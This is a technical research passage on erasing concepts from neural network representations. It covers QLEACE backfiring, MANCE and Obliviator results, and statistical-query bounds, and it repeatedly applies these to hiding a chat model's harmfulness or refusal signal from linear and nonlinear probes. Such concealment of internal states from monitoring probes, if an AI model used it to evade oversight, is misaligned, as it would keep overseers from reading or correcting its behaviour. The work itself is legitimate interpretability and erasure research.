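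$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\eta(x),y)\mid y\big] \;\ge\; L\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\mid y],\,y\big).$$

The average score $\mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\mid y]$ depends only on moments up to order $N$, so it is the same vector for every class. Replacing the polynomial with that constant vector therefore never increases the loss.

The second theorem is the converse. If a constant is the best polynomial of degree $N$, the classes must have equal moments up to order $N$. The theorem requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class $i$ to be bounded. For examples from other classes, this derivative must also be non-zero and must not depend on which class is correct. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets these conditions because its derivative for those examples is the predicted probability of class $i$.

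With two classes and the logistic loss, the reason is easy to see. Start from the best constant, which predicts $y=1$ with probability $\pi_1$, the share of that class. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the coefficient of a product of $n$ coordinates, $x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_n}$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_1-y)\,x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_n}\big] = \pi_0\pi_1\Big(\mathbb{E}[x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_n}\mid y=0]-\mathbb{E}[x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_n}\mid y=1]\Big).$$

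If the two moments differ, a small change to that coefficient lowers the loss. So a cubic polynomial can achieve a lower loss than a constant in example C, where the third moments differ. Example B requires a polynomial of degree four.

Neither theorem limits accuracy. In example C, the threshold that is right 98% of the time corresponds to using $x$ as the score for the group whose common value is 1/7. That score has an average logistic loss of 0.752, worse than the 0.693 of a constant guess. An analyst who reports only the loss of a linear or quadratic probe would miss this threshold.

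Combining several linear scores can also reveal a label that any single linear classifier misses. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, where the labels can be arranged so that no linear classifier does better than a constant prediction. A four-way classifier that picks the largest of four linear scores identifies the quadrant, which determines the label.

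If labels alternate between neighbouring quadrants, the covariances differ, so matching second moments would rule out that arrangement. But dividing a round cloud into eight equal sectors with alternating labels gives two classes with equal means, covariances and third moments, and an eight-way linear classifier still recovers every label. Language models also select tokens by comparing linear scores, so their linear last layer can still reveal a label hidden from linear probes.

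### Moving every class to a common covariance

QLEACE uses optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. Let class $y$ have share $\pi_y$, mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$. The common target is the Gaussian barycentre, the Gaussian with the smallest average squared transport distance to Gaussians with the classes' means and covariances. Its mean and covariance satisfy

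$$\bar\mu=\sum_y \pi_y\mu_y,\qquad \bar\Sigma=\sum_y\pi_y\big(\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma_y\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

Since $\bar\Sigma$ appears on both sides, one solves the second equation by iteration. Each class then gets its own map:

$$T_y(x)=\bar\mu+A_y(x-\mu_y),\qquad A_y=\Sigma_y^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_y^{1/2}\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_y^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_y^{-1/2}.$$

Multiplying out $A_y\Sigma_yA_y$ gives $\bar\Sigma$, so every class ends with the same covariance, whether or not it was originally Gaussian. In one dimension, the target's standard deviation is the average of the class standard deviations. For two equally common classes with standard deviations 1 and 3, QLEACE doubles the first and reduces the second by a third, so both become 2.

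The map requires the correct label of every image. ALF-QLEACE avoids this by using the same projection for every image. It applies LEACE, then deletes the directions along which class variances differ most. This only approximates quadratic erasure, because smaller differences in covariance remain. *MANCE* uses a similar projection on text representations, where nonlinear probes can still detect covariance differences after LEACE. Quirke and Belrose also tried a third method, which edits by gradient-based optimisation.

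### Which networks learned the edited images

The networks ranged from multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear function, to ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, a transformer for images. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFARNet, a set of 200,000 larger images that Belrose and colleagues built. CIFARNet has 20,000 images per class, enough to estimate a covariance matrix with about 150 million entries reasonably well.

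Quirke and Belrose measured ease of learning by prequential description length. The network predicts labels for new data, pays a cost for each prediction and only then trains on those data:

$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_i -\log p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ denotes the weights after training on the earlier data. A network that needs few examples has a short description length. One that needs many has a long one, even if it classifies well in the end.

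LEACE increased the description length and the final loss for all models and datasets, by similar amounts across widths and depths. QLEACE's effect depended on the architecture. It usually slowed learning in multilayer perceptrons and other feedforward networks more than LEACE did. On CIFAR-10, it also slowed learning in Swin and ConvNeXt more than any other method during the early epochs (passes through the training data). But after about 16 epochs, their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of models trained on unedited images, an effect Quirke and Belrose call backfiring.

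The table gives mean description lengths on CIFAR-10 after they rescaled every pixel coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. Lower values mean easier learning.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
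| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Judging by their size, these numbers seem to be in units of 10,000 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). Giving all ten classes equal probability for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would produce a description length of 11.5 in those units. If so, the multilayer perceptron learned almost nothing after QLEACE, while ConvNeXt's description length was only a third of its value for unedited images. QLEACE also backfired with Swin, but Swin's loss stayed high for so long that its description length remained above the unedited value.

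An analyst who tried only a multilayer perceptron on these images would have concluded that the label was gone, and one who trained a Swin model for ten epochs would probably have concluded the same. But architecture alone does not explain the difference, because every two- and three-layer multilayer perceptron backfired on CIFARNet.

The approximate methods had milder effects. The gradient-based edit slowed learning in all architectures, but in feedforward networks it often did so much less than QLEACE, which may mean that some quadratic information survived. ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone, although it includes LEACE as its first step. Quirke and Belrose speculate that deleting high-variance directions evens out the data, making it easier to learn. They tried to test this by rescaling the pixels, but the results were ambiguous. In the table, ALF-QLEACE is worse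 than LEACE for the two simpler networks and better for the two modern ones, but the Swin average varied by 1.20 between runs.

### Learning from higher moments alone

The networks may have learned traces of the edit, so backfiring does not establish that the original photographs differed in their higher moments. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*. They wrote each image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If shifting an image leaves the statistics unchanged, the amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases affect only higher moments.

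Ricci and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. When they set all amplitudes in both classes to one, the networks still learned to do this, but began much later. This edit is the same for every image, so it cannot add information about the class, and the networks must have used differences already present in the phases. But real textures are only approximately unchanged by shifts, so some differences in mean or covariance may have remained.

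Learning was considerably faster when both classes shared the natural amplitudes of cotton, which are much larger for long waves than for short ones. These shared amplitudes do not distinguish the classes, but they concentrate the variance in a few directions, which narrows the search. However, only the lace images were altered to match the amplitudes, and this could have left artifacts in them. The comparison was cleaner for a ResNet18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes, because every image received the same average amplitudes. Learning was again faster than with flat amplitudes.

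Ricci and colleagues' theory describes a single neuron trained on two classes with equal means and covariances but different fourth moments. If all $N$ coordinates have the same variance, the neuron fails to find the relevant directions when the number of training examples grows more slowly than $N^3$. If the relevant directions are among those with the most variance, they conjecture that only slightly more than $N$ examples are enough.

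Standardising activations before training a probe could therefore make a higher-moment difference harder to learn. Leaving the variances unchanged would help only if the difference lies in high-variance directions. In OLMo-3 the refusal direction is in the lowest tenth of directions by variance, so an analyst should probably train probes both with and without standardising.

### How an edit can add label information

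Quirke and Belrose attribute backfiring to the way QLEACE uses labels. It applies a different map to each class, so a network that can identify which map produced an image can also classify the image. Because the classes have equal means and covariances, the first two moments can't reveal which map was used, but higher moments can.

A coordinate with two possible values is enough to show the effect. Suppose it equals 1 for 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones, and 0 otherwise. The best classifier on this coordinate is right 60% of the time. The variances are already equal, so QLEACE only has to make the means equal, which it does by subtracting 0.1 from harmful values and adding 0.1 to harmless ones.

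| Group | Values before | Values after | Mean after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 (40%), 1 (60%) | −0.1 (40%), 0.9 (60%) | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Harmless | 0 (60%), 1 (40%) | 0.1 (60%), 1.1 (40%) | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The groups no longer share any value, so the best possible classifier is now right every time. Even a single threshold improves, from 60% to 70% accuracy. If the groups had been Gaussian, the same method would have made them identical. The outcome therefore depends on how far the original data are from Gaussian. Photographs are very far from Gaussian because they have edges and a limited range of pixel values.

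*Oracle LEACE*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, had already described this risk for a simpler edit that shifts each class by a different amount. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the shifted data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Standard LEACE cannot have this effect because its output is a fixed function of $x$, which by the data-processing inequality cannot contain more information about the label than $x$ does.

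Research on "unlearnable" image datasets supports the same explanation. Publishers of such datasets alter images to stop others from training useful models on them. One method, CUDA, blurs each class with its own filter. A blur is a linear operation, like a QLEACE map. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports that networks learn the link between filter and label instead of the image content. Randomly sharpening the images and removing some frequencies broke that link, and test accuracy rose by 55.25% for CIFAR-10, 36% for CIFAR-100 and 40.4% for ImageNet-100.

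### Edits that depend on a model's own judgement of harm

If a chat model's own classification of harm determined which of QLEACE's two maps to apply, the edited activation could reveal that classification even if it was barely detectable before the edit.

If the model computes the judgement from the same activation that it then edits, the edited activation is a function of the original, so by the data-processing inequality the edit cannot add information. It might still make existing information easier to extract, for instance by opening a gap between two overlapping groups. If the judgement comes from other token positions or an earlier layer, the edit can add information that the original activation did not contain.

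EleutherAI suggests that label-dependent erasure is most useful on a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces that erasure leaves. Freezing the model may keep its later layers from picking up the label, but it doesn't stop an analyst from training a new probe on the edited activations, much as Quirke and Belrose trained new networks on edited images.

A second problem is that mistakes in the judgement leave some of the mean difference in place. Suppose the defence shifts each activation towards the other group by half the original mean difference, and the judgement is right 95% of the time regardless of the activation's value. The misjudged 5% of prompts move the wrong way, so a tenth of the original mean difference remains between truly harmful and harmless prompts.

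A defender could avoid both problems by applying one fixed linear map $M$ to every activation, but exact matching then becomes expensive. The covariances are equal after the edit only if

$$M(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0)M^\top=0.$$

If $\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0$ has $p$ positive and $q$ negative eigenvalues, $M$ can keep at most $d-\max(p,q)$ dimensions. It keeps none if the harmful group has more variance in every direction, even by 1%. If no eigenvalue is zero, the defender loses at least 2,048 of 4,096 dimensions, with the minimum loss possible only when $p=q$. ALF-QLEACE keeps more dimensions because it deletes only the largest differences, so a quadratic classifier may still use the differences that remain.

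## Language-model representations after linear and quadratic erasure

Image classes can easily differ in higher moments even when their means and covariances match, because photographs are far from Gaussian, but the same may not be true of language-model activations. The closest measurements come from *MANCE*, which erases concepts in stages and trains a new neural probe after each stage. After the first two stages, which target the means and the largest differences in covariance, probes could still detect two of the three concepts tested. Because the second stage matches the covariances only partially, some of what the probes detected may have been remaining differences in covariance.

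### Probe accuracy after each stage of MANCE

Of the 119 settings, 80 concern attributes of face photographs. The other 39 pair each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a response to a prompt. Each of these 39 settings uses 7,200 activations from the model's middle layer to fit the eraser and 2,400 to test it.

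LEACE first equalises the class means. A step called CovMatch then finds the two eigenvectors of $\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0$ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. It deletes these two directions, along with any mean difference that estimation error has left. If the columns of $D$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, each activation becomes

$$x' = x - DD^\top x .$$

The last stage edits the activations against a neural probe for 60 rounds. Each round computes the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest and keeps only the part along which nearby unedited activations vary. It then moves the activation along that part by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds because it may detect information the old one missed.

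The table gives the accuracy of new probes in per cent, averaged over the 13 models.

| Concept | Always guessing the larger class | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

With equal means, nonlinear probes still beat guessing by 13 to 22 percentage points. A defence that equalised only the means would probably leave them a similar advantage. CovMatch removed nearly all of this advantage for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender.

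The averages don't show how much the models differed. For safety in Qwen2.5-1.5B, CovMatch reduced probe accuracy from 75.9% to 51.0%, the rate expected from guessing, but in Mistral-7B it reduced accuracy only from 82.5% to 81.1%. For sycophancy in Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 55.1%, so almost all the information the probe could use after LEACE depended on two directions.

The full method did little damage on its own control tasks. For gender, a probe for the person's profession lost 1.4 points of accuracy on average. For safety, accuracy at identifying the more helpful response did not change. Restricting the edits to directions in which natural activations vary seems to matter, since a version without this restriction left probes 6 to 10 points above guessing.

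### Why deleting two directions is not a covariance match

CovMatch deletes two directions, which removes every difference between the groups along them, including differences in third and higher moments. It does not fully match the groups' covariances, because it leaves them unchanged in the remaining 894 to 5,374 directions, depending on the model.

The remaining differences can be large in total. Suppose the two groups are Gaussian with equal means, and one has 1.5 times the variance of the other along each of 50 independent directions. The best quadratic classifier is right 84.4% of the time, and deleting two of these directions lowers its accuracy only to 83.9%. The small drop for safety in Mistral-7B could therefore come from covariance differences spread over many directions, from higher moments, or from both.

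*MANCE* attributes the remaining eigenvectors to noise and reports that deleting more of them does not reduce leakage, the amount a probe can still recover. However, the results it cites compare complete methods and do not vary the number of deleted directions. Even if the claim holds, the remaining eigenvectors could carry a real difference spread across so many directions that no single one contributes much. Estimation error is also a concern, because the safety data contain about 3,600 training examples per class, fewer than the number of dimensions in the widest models.

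The scale of the coordinates affects which directions CovMatch selects. A direction with variances of 100 and 104 has a larger eigenvalue than one with variances of 1 and 3, but the first allows only about 50.5% accuracy, while the second allows about 63%. SAVE avoids this problem by standardising the data first.

A quadratic probe trained after CovMatch would help distinguish between the explanations. If it did no better than chance while a neural probe still succeeded, the remaining information would probably lie in higher moments. Without that comparison, the 68.7% for gender and 62.5% for safety show that information survives both stages, but not which moments contain it.

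### Probes that fail to learn

Some of the low accuracies may reflect failed probes. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the rate for guessing, but 60.6% after CovMatch had deleted further directions. CovMatch applies the same projection to every activation, so it cannot add information about the label, and the first probe must have missed information that was already there.

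The results for the full method have the same weakness. The final test uses a smaller probe than the editing loop, with 128 hidden units instead of 512 and 200 training steps instead of 800. The table also reports the round with the lowest leakage on the test data, among rounds that lowered the control task's score by at most five points. If probes sometimes fail to train, this selection favours rounds in which the probe failed. The 51.2% accuracy for safety is therefore good evidence that the method works against that small probe, but weak evidence that the activations no longer contain the label.

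### From kernel features to whole distributions

Kernel-based erasure methods try to remove more than a fixed list of moments. An early version, kernelised concept erasure (2022), maps each activation $x$ to a vector of nonlinear features $\phi(x)$ and applies linear erasure to those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against linear classifiers in the chosen feature space.

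A one-dimensional example shows how a nonlinear probe can recover what linear erasure deletes. Let harmless activations follow $N(0,1)$ and harmful ones $N(0,3)$, and let the features be $x$ and $x^2$. The group means differ only in the second feature, so linear erasure deletes it. The remaining feature, $x$, is useless to a linear classifier, but a probe can square it, and the best rule is still right 63% of the time.

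Editing the activation itself until the average features agree closes this gap. With features $x$ and $x^2$, the result is ordinary matching of means and variances, which leaves examples B and C intact. With a characteristic kernel, exact agreement would make the two distributions identical. Saillenfest and Lemberger pursue this goal with a projection that keeps $r$ dimensions. They choose a matrix $U$ with $r$ columns to minimise

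$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(UU^\top x \mid y=1,\; UU^\top x \mid y=0\big)+\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U-I\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the second term keeps the columns close to perpendicular unit vectors. Their kernel adds up five Gaussian kernels, with widths from an eighth of the typical distance between activations to twice that distance. The method struggled to remove strong linear signals, so a better version applies LEACE first.

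Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a neural network to produce a new representation $z$. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero for characteristic kernels exactly when two variables are independent. For a label that is 0 or 1, with the label itself as its only feature, HSIC is a rescaled MMD:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(x,y)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}[(y-\pi_1)\,\phi(x)]\,\big\rVert^2=(\pi_0\pi_1)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 .$$

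The two methods therefore have nearly the same target for erasure and differ mainly in the edits they allow and the information they try to keep. If $s$ is the concept to erase, $x$ the original activation, $x_i$ the input to the current round and $t$ the label of a useful task, Obliviator minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s)-\tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x)-\tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x_i)-\tau_t\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,t).$$

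The last term is omitted when no task labels are available. The full kernel would take too much computation, so the method approximates it with 1,500 to 6,000 random features, which are cosines of random projections. A second step selects functions of $z$ that have zero covariance with the concept and preserve as much of the other information as possible. Those functions become the input to the next round.

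Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep the HSIC penalty but preserve information by reconstruction. An encoder $e$ compresses the activation to a code, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label:

$$\min_{e,g}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-g(e(x),s)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),s).$$

Since the decoder receives the label, the code has no need to contain it. If the code $z=e(x)$ is independent of $s$, the information it shares with $x$ is

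$$I(x;z)=H(x\mid s)-H(x\mid z,s),$$

where $H$ denotes entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so the code keeps as much information as any label-independent code can. The theorem describes an ideal solution, and training may not reach it.

All three methods have been tested on removing gender from BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent. Always guessing the larger gender class would give about 54%.

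| Method | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| MMD projection after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| MMD projection after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The last three rows come from Simai and colleagues, who used neural probes with five hidden layers and reported the most accurate of three training runs. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard neural probe from scikit-learn, so their gender figures may look better only because their probe was weaker. Profession accuracy clearly fell in every case, but a better way of preserving information reduced the drop from about 24 points to 6, so much of the loss came from the methods rather than from a necessary link between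 gender and profession.

Erasing a concept lowers task accuracy more when the concept is correlated with the task. Akbari and colleagues removed dialect, a proxy for race, from representations of happy and sad tweets. When both dialects were equally common in happy and sad tweets, reducing dialect accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, the same reduction lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. Harmful requests are also concentrated in certain topics, so removing all information about harmfulness could damage a model's knowledge of those topics.

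### When one adversary fails and another succeeds

Akbari and colleagues first tried to erase gender with a single neural network, without Obliviator's repeated rounds. Neural probes with two hidden layers then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a kernel probe, was right about 80% of the time. After a further step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine, so the gender information had survived the erasure and the neural probes had initially failed to learn it.

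An eraser can produce this result without removing any information. Suppose harmless activations lie between 0 and 1 on a line and harmful ones between 1 and 2. A map could cut each interval into 1,000 strips and alternate the harmless strips with the harmful ones. A kernel much wider than a strip would measure almost no difference between the two distributions. But the map is invertible, and anyone who knows where the strips are can recover every label. A kernel narrower than a strip could also detect the pattern, given several thousand examples to fill the strips. Akbari and colleagues warn of this possibility and conclude that true erasure has to make the distributions themselves overlap.

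A hidden direction is a problem even without strips. Like MMD in the full space, Obliviator's random projections barely detect the difference in example B in 4,096 dimensions. The eraser could therefore leave that difference in place and still measure a dependence close to zero. A probe that started its search near the right direction could then find the difference.

Akbari and colleagues report the best of ten attacks: three training runs of a neural probe and seven settings of a support vector machine. Larger neural probes and random forests did not recover more from Obliviator's final representations. They also checked accuracy on the training data, reasoning that a flexible probe should at least memorise the examples if the classes remain separable, and found that it fell to near chance too. These results are much stronger evidence of erasure than one failed probe, although all these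 attacks could miss a pattern that needs far more data to learn.

*MANCE* reports weaker results for Obliviator on activations from newer models. When Obliviator could lower accuracy on the control task by at most one point, probe accuracy stayed an average of 4.3 points above chance across the 39 text settings. With a limit of five points, Obliviator did not reduce gender probes to chance accuracy in any of the 13 models. These limits stop the erasure early, so the results do not contradict the near-complete erasure that Akbari and colleagues achieved with a larger loss of accuracy.

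### Maps that equalise both moments exactly

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, give a closed-form map that matches the two classes' means and covariances. It leaves one class unchanged and moves the other with the same formula as QLEACE, using the unchanged class's mean and covariance as the target. Among maps of the form $Wx+b$ that achieve this match, it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

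Simai and colleagues applied this map to toxicity in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B. New probes identified the original label of the edited states with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for unedited states and 50% for guessing. The topic of the prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so a method that preserved topic perfectly could not reduce probe accuracy much below that. The accuracy of a topic probe trained on unedited states fell from 52.0% to 41.7% when it was applied to the edited ones.

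The same map raised probe accuracy for gender in Llama-2-7B from 78.1% to 89.1%. Matching only the means raised it to 93.8%, and raised probe accuracy for toxicity in Qwen to 99.2%. These increases resemble the backfiring of QLEACE on images. The edits must have depended on the label and left information about it in the activations, because shifting every activation by the same amount could not have made the label easier to predict.

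These results are better evidence about label-dependent edits than about what remains when the two groups have equal moments. If the experiment mapped each group onto the other's mean and covariance, it swapped the moments instead of equalising them. Measuring the means and covariances of the edited states would show whether this happened.

Someone who knows the map can undo it. When Simai and colleagues applied the inverse map and trained new probes, accuracy for toxicity rose from 71.3% to 84.9%. If they applied the same inverse to every state, it cannot have changed how much information the states contained. In that case, the edited states allowed at least 13.6 points more accuracy than the earlier probes achieved. If a model's weights are public, an analyst can read any such map from the files and invert it. Their own encoder outputs only 512 dimensions, so it has no inverse, but probes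 still recovered toxicity with 77.1% accuracy after decoding with the opposite label.

### Gender, toxicity and safety as stand-ins for refusal

The safety labels in *MANCE* are the nearest substitute for refusal, but they describe responses rather than requests. A refusal of a dangerous request may count as a safe response, so the safe class can include text about harmful requests. Toxicity, like hate speech, is also an imperfect substitute because a dangerous request can be polite. The results therefore give a reasonable idea of how activations can differ in more than their means, but the accuracies may not carry over to refusal.

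The methods also have an easier task than a defender does, because most of the experiments pass edited activations to a probe, not back to the language model. Obliviator can change the number of dimensions, and *MANCE* points out that its output then can't simply replace the original activation. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen's final states with decoded ones, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Passing the states through the encoder and decoder without changing the concept did similar damage, so reconstruction error was the cause. A larger code brought perplexity down to 10.9, still about three times the original value.

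Simai and colleagues chose the final layer for their edit because attention in later layers can partly undo an earlier edit by reading positions that were left unchanged. For refusal, the final layer is probably too late, because earlier layers have already used information about the request.

Profession is a useful control task for gender because a model can identify most professions without knowing a person's gender. But a model needs to recognise harmful requests in order to refuse them. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity: a model that has lost the concept may no longer recognise toxic text, and could produce more of it. The small losses on control tasks in *MANCE* are therefore weak evidence about how much hiding refusal would damage a model's behaviour. A relevant test would put the edited activations back into a chat model and measure how often it still refuses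 harmful requests and answers harmless ones, as well as what new probes can recover.

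## How many samples a hidden direction needs

Example B hides a difference in fourth moments along one direction among 4,096. FOBI would need about 50 million harmful prompts to find that direction, and a standard kernel test would need about 100 trillion per group just to detect the difference. A better method might need far fewer. Research on non-Gaussian component analysis covers how few samples any method could use, and how few any fast method could use.

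In the standard version of the problem, activations are standard Gaussian except along an unknown unit vector $v$, where they follow another distribution $A$. The first $k-1$ moments of $A$ match those of the Gaussian, and the $k$-th differs by

$$\lambda = \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{A}[t^k] - \mathbb{E}_{N(0,1)}[t^k]\,\big| > 0 .$$

Example B has $k=4$ and $\lambda = 0.82$. Harmless prompts do not help the analyst here, because they follow the standard Gaussian, which a computer can sample without limit.

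### Enough information and enough computing time

With unlimited data, the analyst can identify $v$ whenever $A$ is not Gaussian, because the projected data are furthest from Gaussian along $v$. With $n$ harmful prompts, whether the analyst can find $v$ depends on $n\lambda^2$. Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, describe three ranges. If $n\lambda^2$ is well below $d$, no method works. If it is above about $d^{k/2}$, fast methods work. In between, in what they call the conjectured hard phase, the data contain enough information, but the known general method is to try a fine grid of directions whose size grows exponentially with $d$.

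In example B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the harmful and harmless distributions is about 0.034 nats. One harmful prompt therefore carries at most that much information about $v$, and 400 prompts carry at most 14 nats. Only about one in $10^{257}$ random directions has a cosine of at least 0.5 to $v$, so finding one takes about 593 nats. By Fano's inequality, which relates information to error rates, a method needs at least about 8,700 harmful prompts to succeed more than half the time.

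Labels do not remove the difficulty when the two groups are mirror images. Dudeja and Hsu show this for odd $k$ by turning an unlabelled problem into a labelled one. They toss a fair coin for each activation. If it lands heads, they keep the activation and label it harmful; if it lands tails, they reverse the activation's sign and label it harmless. Any method that finds $v$ from the labelled data can therefore also be used to find it from the unlabelled data.

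A new example, D, shows how much such a pair of groups can differ. Along $v$, harmful activations follow a standard Gaussian restricted to values between −1.18 and 0 or above 1.18 (the exact cut-off is $\sqrt{2\ln 2}$). Harmless activations take the remaining values, which are the mirror image. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, and their third moments are 1.11 and −1.11. An analyst who knew $v$ could classify every prompt correctly, and even a threshold at zero would be right 76% of the time. But the pooled activations are exactly Gaussian in every direction, so methods that ignore the labels find nothing. With $k=3$, fast methods need on the order of $d^{3/2}/\lambda^2$, or about 210,000 prompts. The growth condition in Luo and colleagues' proof for third moments suggests 69 billion, but that condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

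### Why simple averages reveal so little

Researchers usually support the claim that the middle range is hard by proving that a broad class of algorithms fails there. One such class is the statistical-query (SQ) algorithms, which Michael Kearns introduced. These algorithms choose a function $f$ with values between −1 and 1 and receive its average over the data, without seeing individual activations. The average can be off by up to a tolerance $\tau$, and the error can be adversarial. An ordinary algorithm can answer such a query by averaging about $1/\tau^2$ samples (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024, *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians*).

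The class includes principal component methods, moment and tensor methods, and many local searches, so it covers most of the approaches in the earlier sections. In 2016 Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that matched moments make queries from this class nearly uninformative. Their proof compares the hidden-direction distributions for different choices of $v$.

Let $g$ be the standard Gaussian density, let $p_v$ be the density with hidden direction $v$, and let $r_v = p_v/g - 1$ be the relative difference between them. One can write $r_v$ using Hermite polynomials $h_i$, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian and have an average square of 1:

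$$r_v(x) = \sum_{i\ge k} a_i\, h_i(v^\top x).$$

The sum starts at $k$ because all lower moments match. For two directions $u$ and $v$, $h_i(u^\top x)$ and $h_i(v^\top x)$ have correlation $(u^\top v)^i$, and polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_g[r_u r_v]\big| \;\le\; |u^\top v|^k\,\chi^2, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{i\ge k} a_i^2 .$$

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so each additional matched moment makes their distributions about 64 times less correlated. At $k=4$, the combined factor is $64^{-4}$, or about one in 16.8 million.

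Now suppose that one query could reveal any of $m$ different hidden directions, because for each of them the average of $f$ exceeds its Gaussian value by at least $\tau$. If every pair of these directions has a correlation of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$m\tau \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_g\Big[f\sum_{j=1}^m r_{v_j}\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{m\chi^2 + m^2\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \;\le\; \frac{\chi^2}{\tau^2-\varepsilon}\quad\text{if } \tau^2>\varepsilon .$$

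Each query can rule out only a limited number of directions, but a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so an algorithm must either make very many queries or use a tolerance small enough that $\tau^2$ is comparable to $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $d^{-k/2}$, answering one query at that tolerance takes about $d^{k/2}$ samples.

In example B, $\chi^2$ is about 0.071. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold about $6\times10^{17}$ directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.2. A query with the tolerance that 4,400 prompts could provide rules out at most about 1,250 of these directions, so an SQ algorithm would need about $5\times10^{14}$ queries. This guarantee applies to far fewer than the 16.8 million prompts that $d^{k/2}$ gives, because that formula describes only how the requirement grows with $d$.

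Diakonikolas and colleagues stress that these theorems limit running time. An SQ algorithm can use close to the minimum number of samples if it can make exponentially many queries, for instance by testing candidate directions one by one.

### Weaker assumptions and stronger algorithms

The 2016 result assumes that $\chi^2$ is finite, which fails whenever $A$ gives positive probability to a single value, as in example C. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) removed this condition and extended the result to hidden subspaces of several dimensions. If $m$ is even and the first $m$ moments match, an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of roughly $d^{-m/4}$, which corresponds to $d^{m/2}$ samples.

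When only the means and covariances match, $m=2$ and the bound is about $d$. This is no more than the information limit, so the theorem does not establish a gap for example C. A gap appears once the first four moments match.

The 2024 theorem also covers imperfect matching. If every suitably scaled polynomial of degree $m$ has an average within $\nu$ of its Gaussian value, the guarantee applies only to queries with tolerance above about $\nu$. A defender who achieved $\nu = 0.01$ could not rely on the theorem against an analyst with much more than 10,000 samples.

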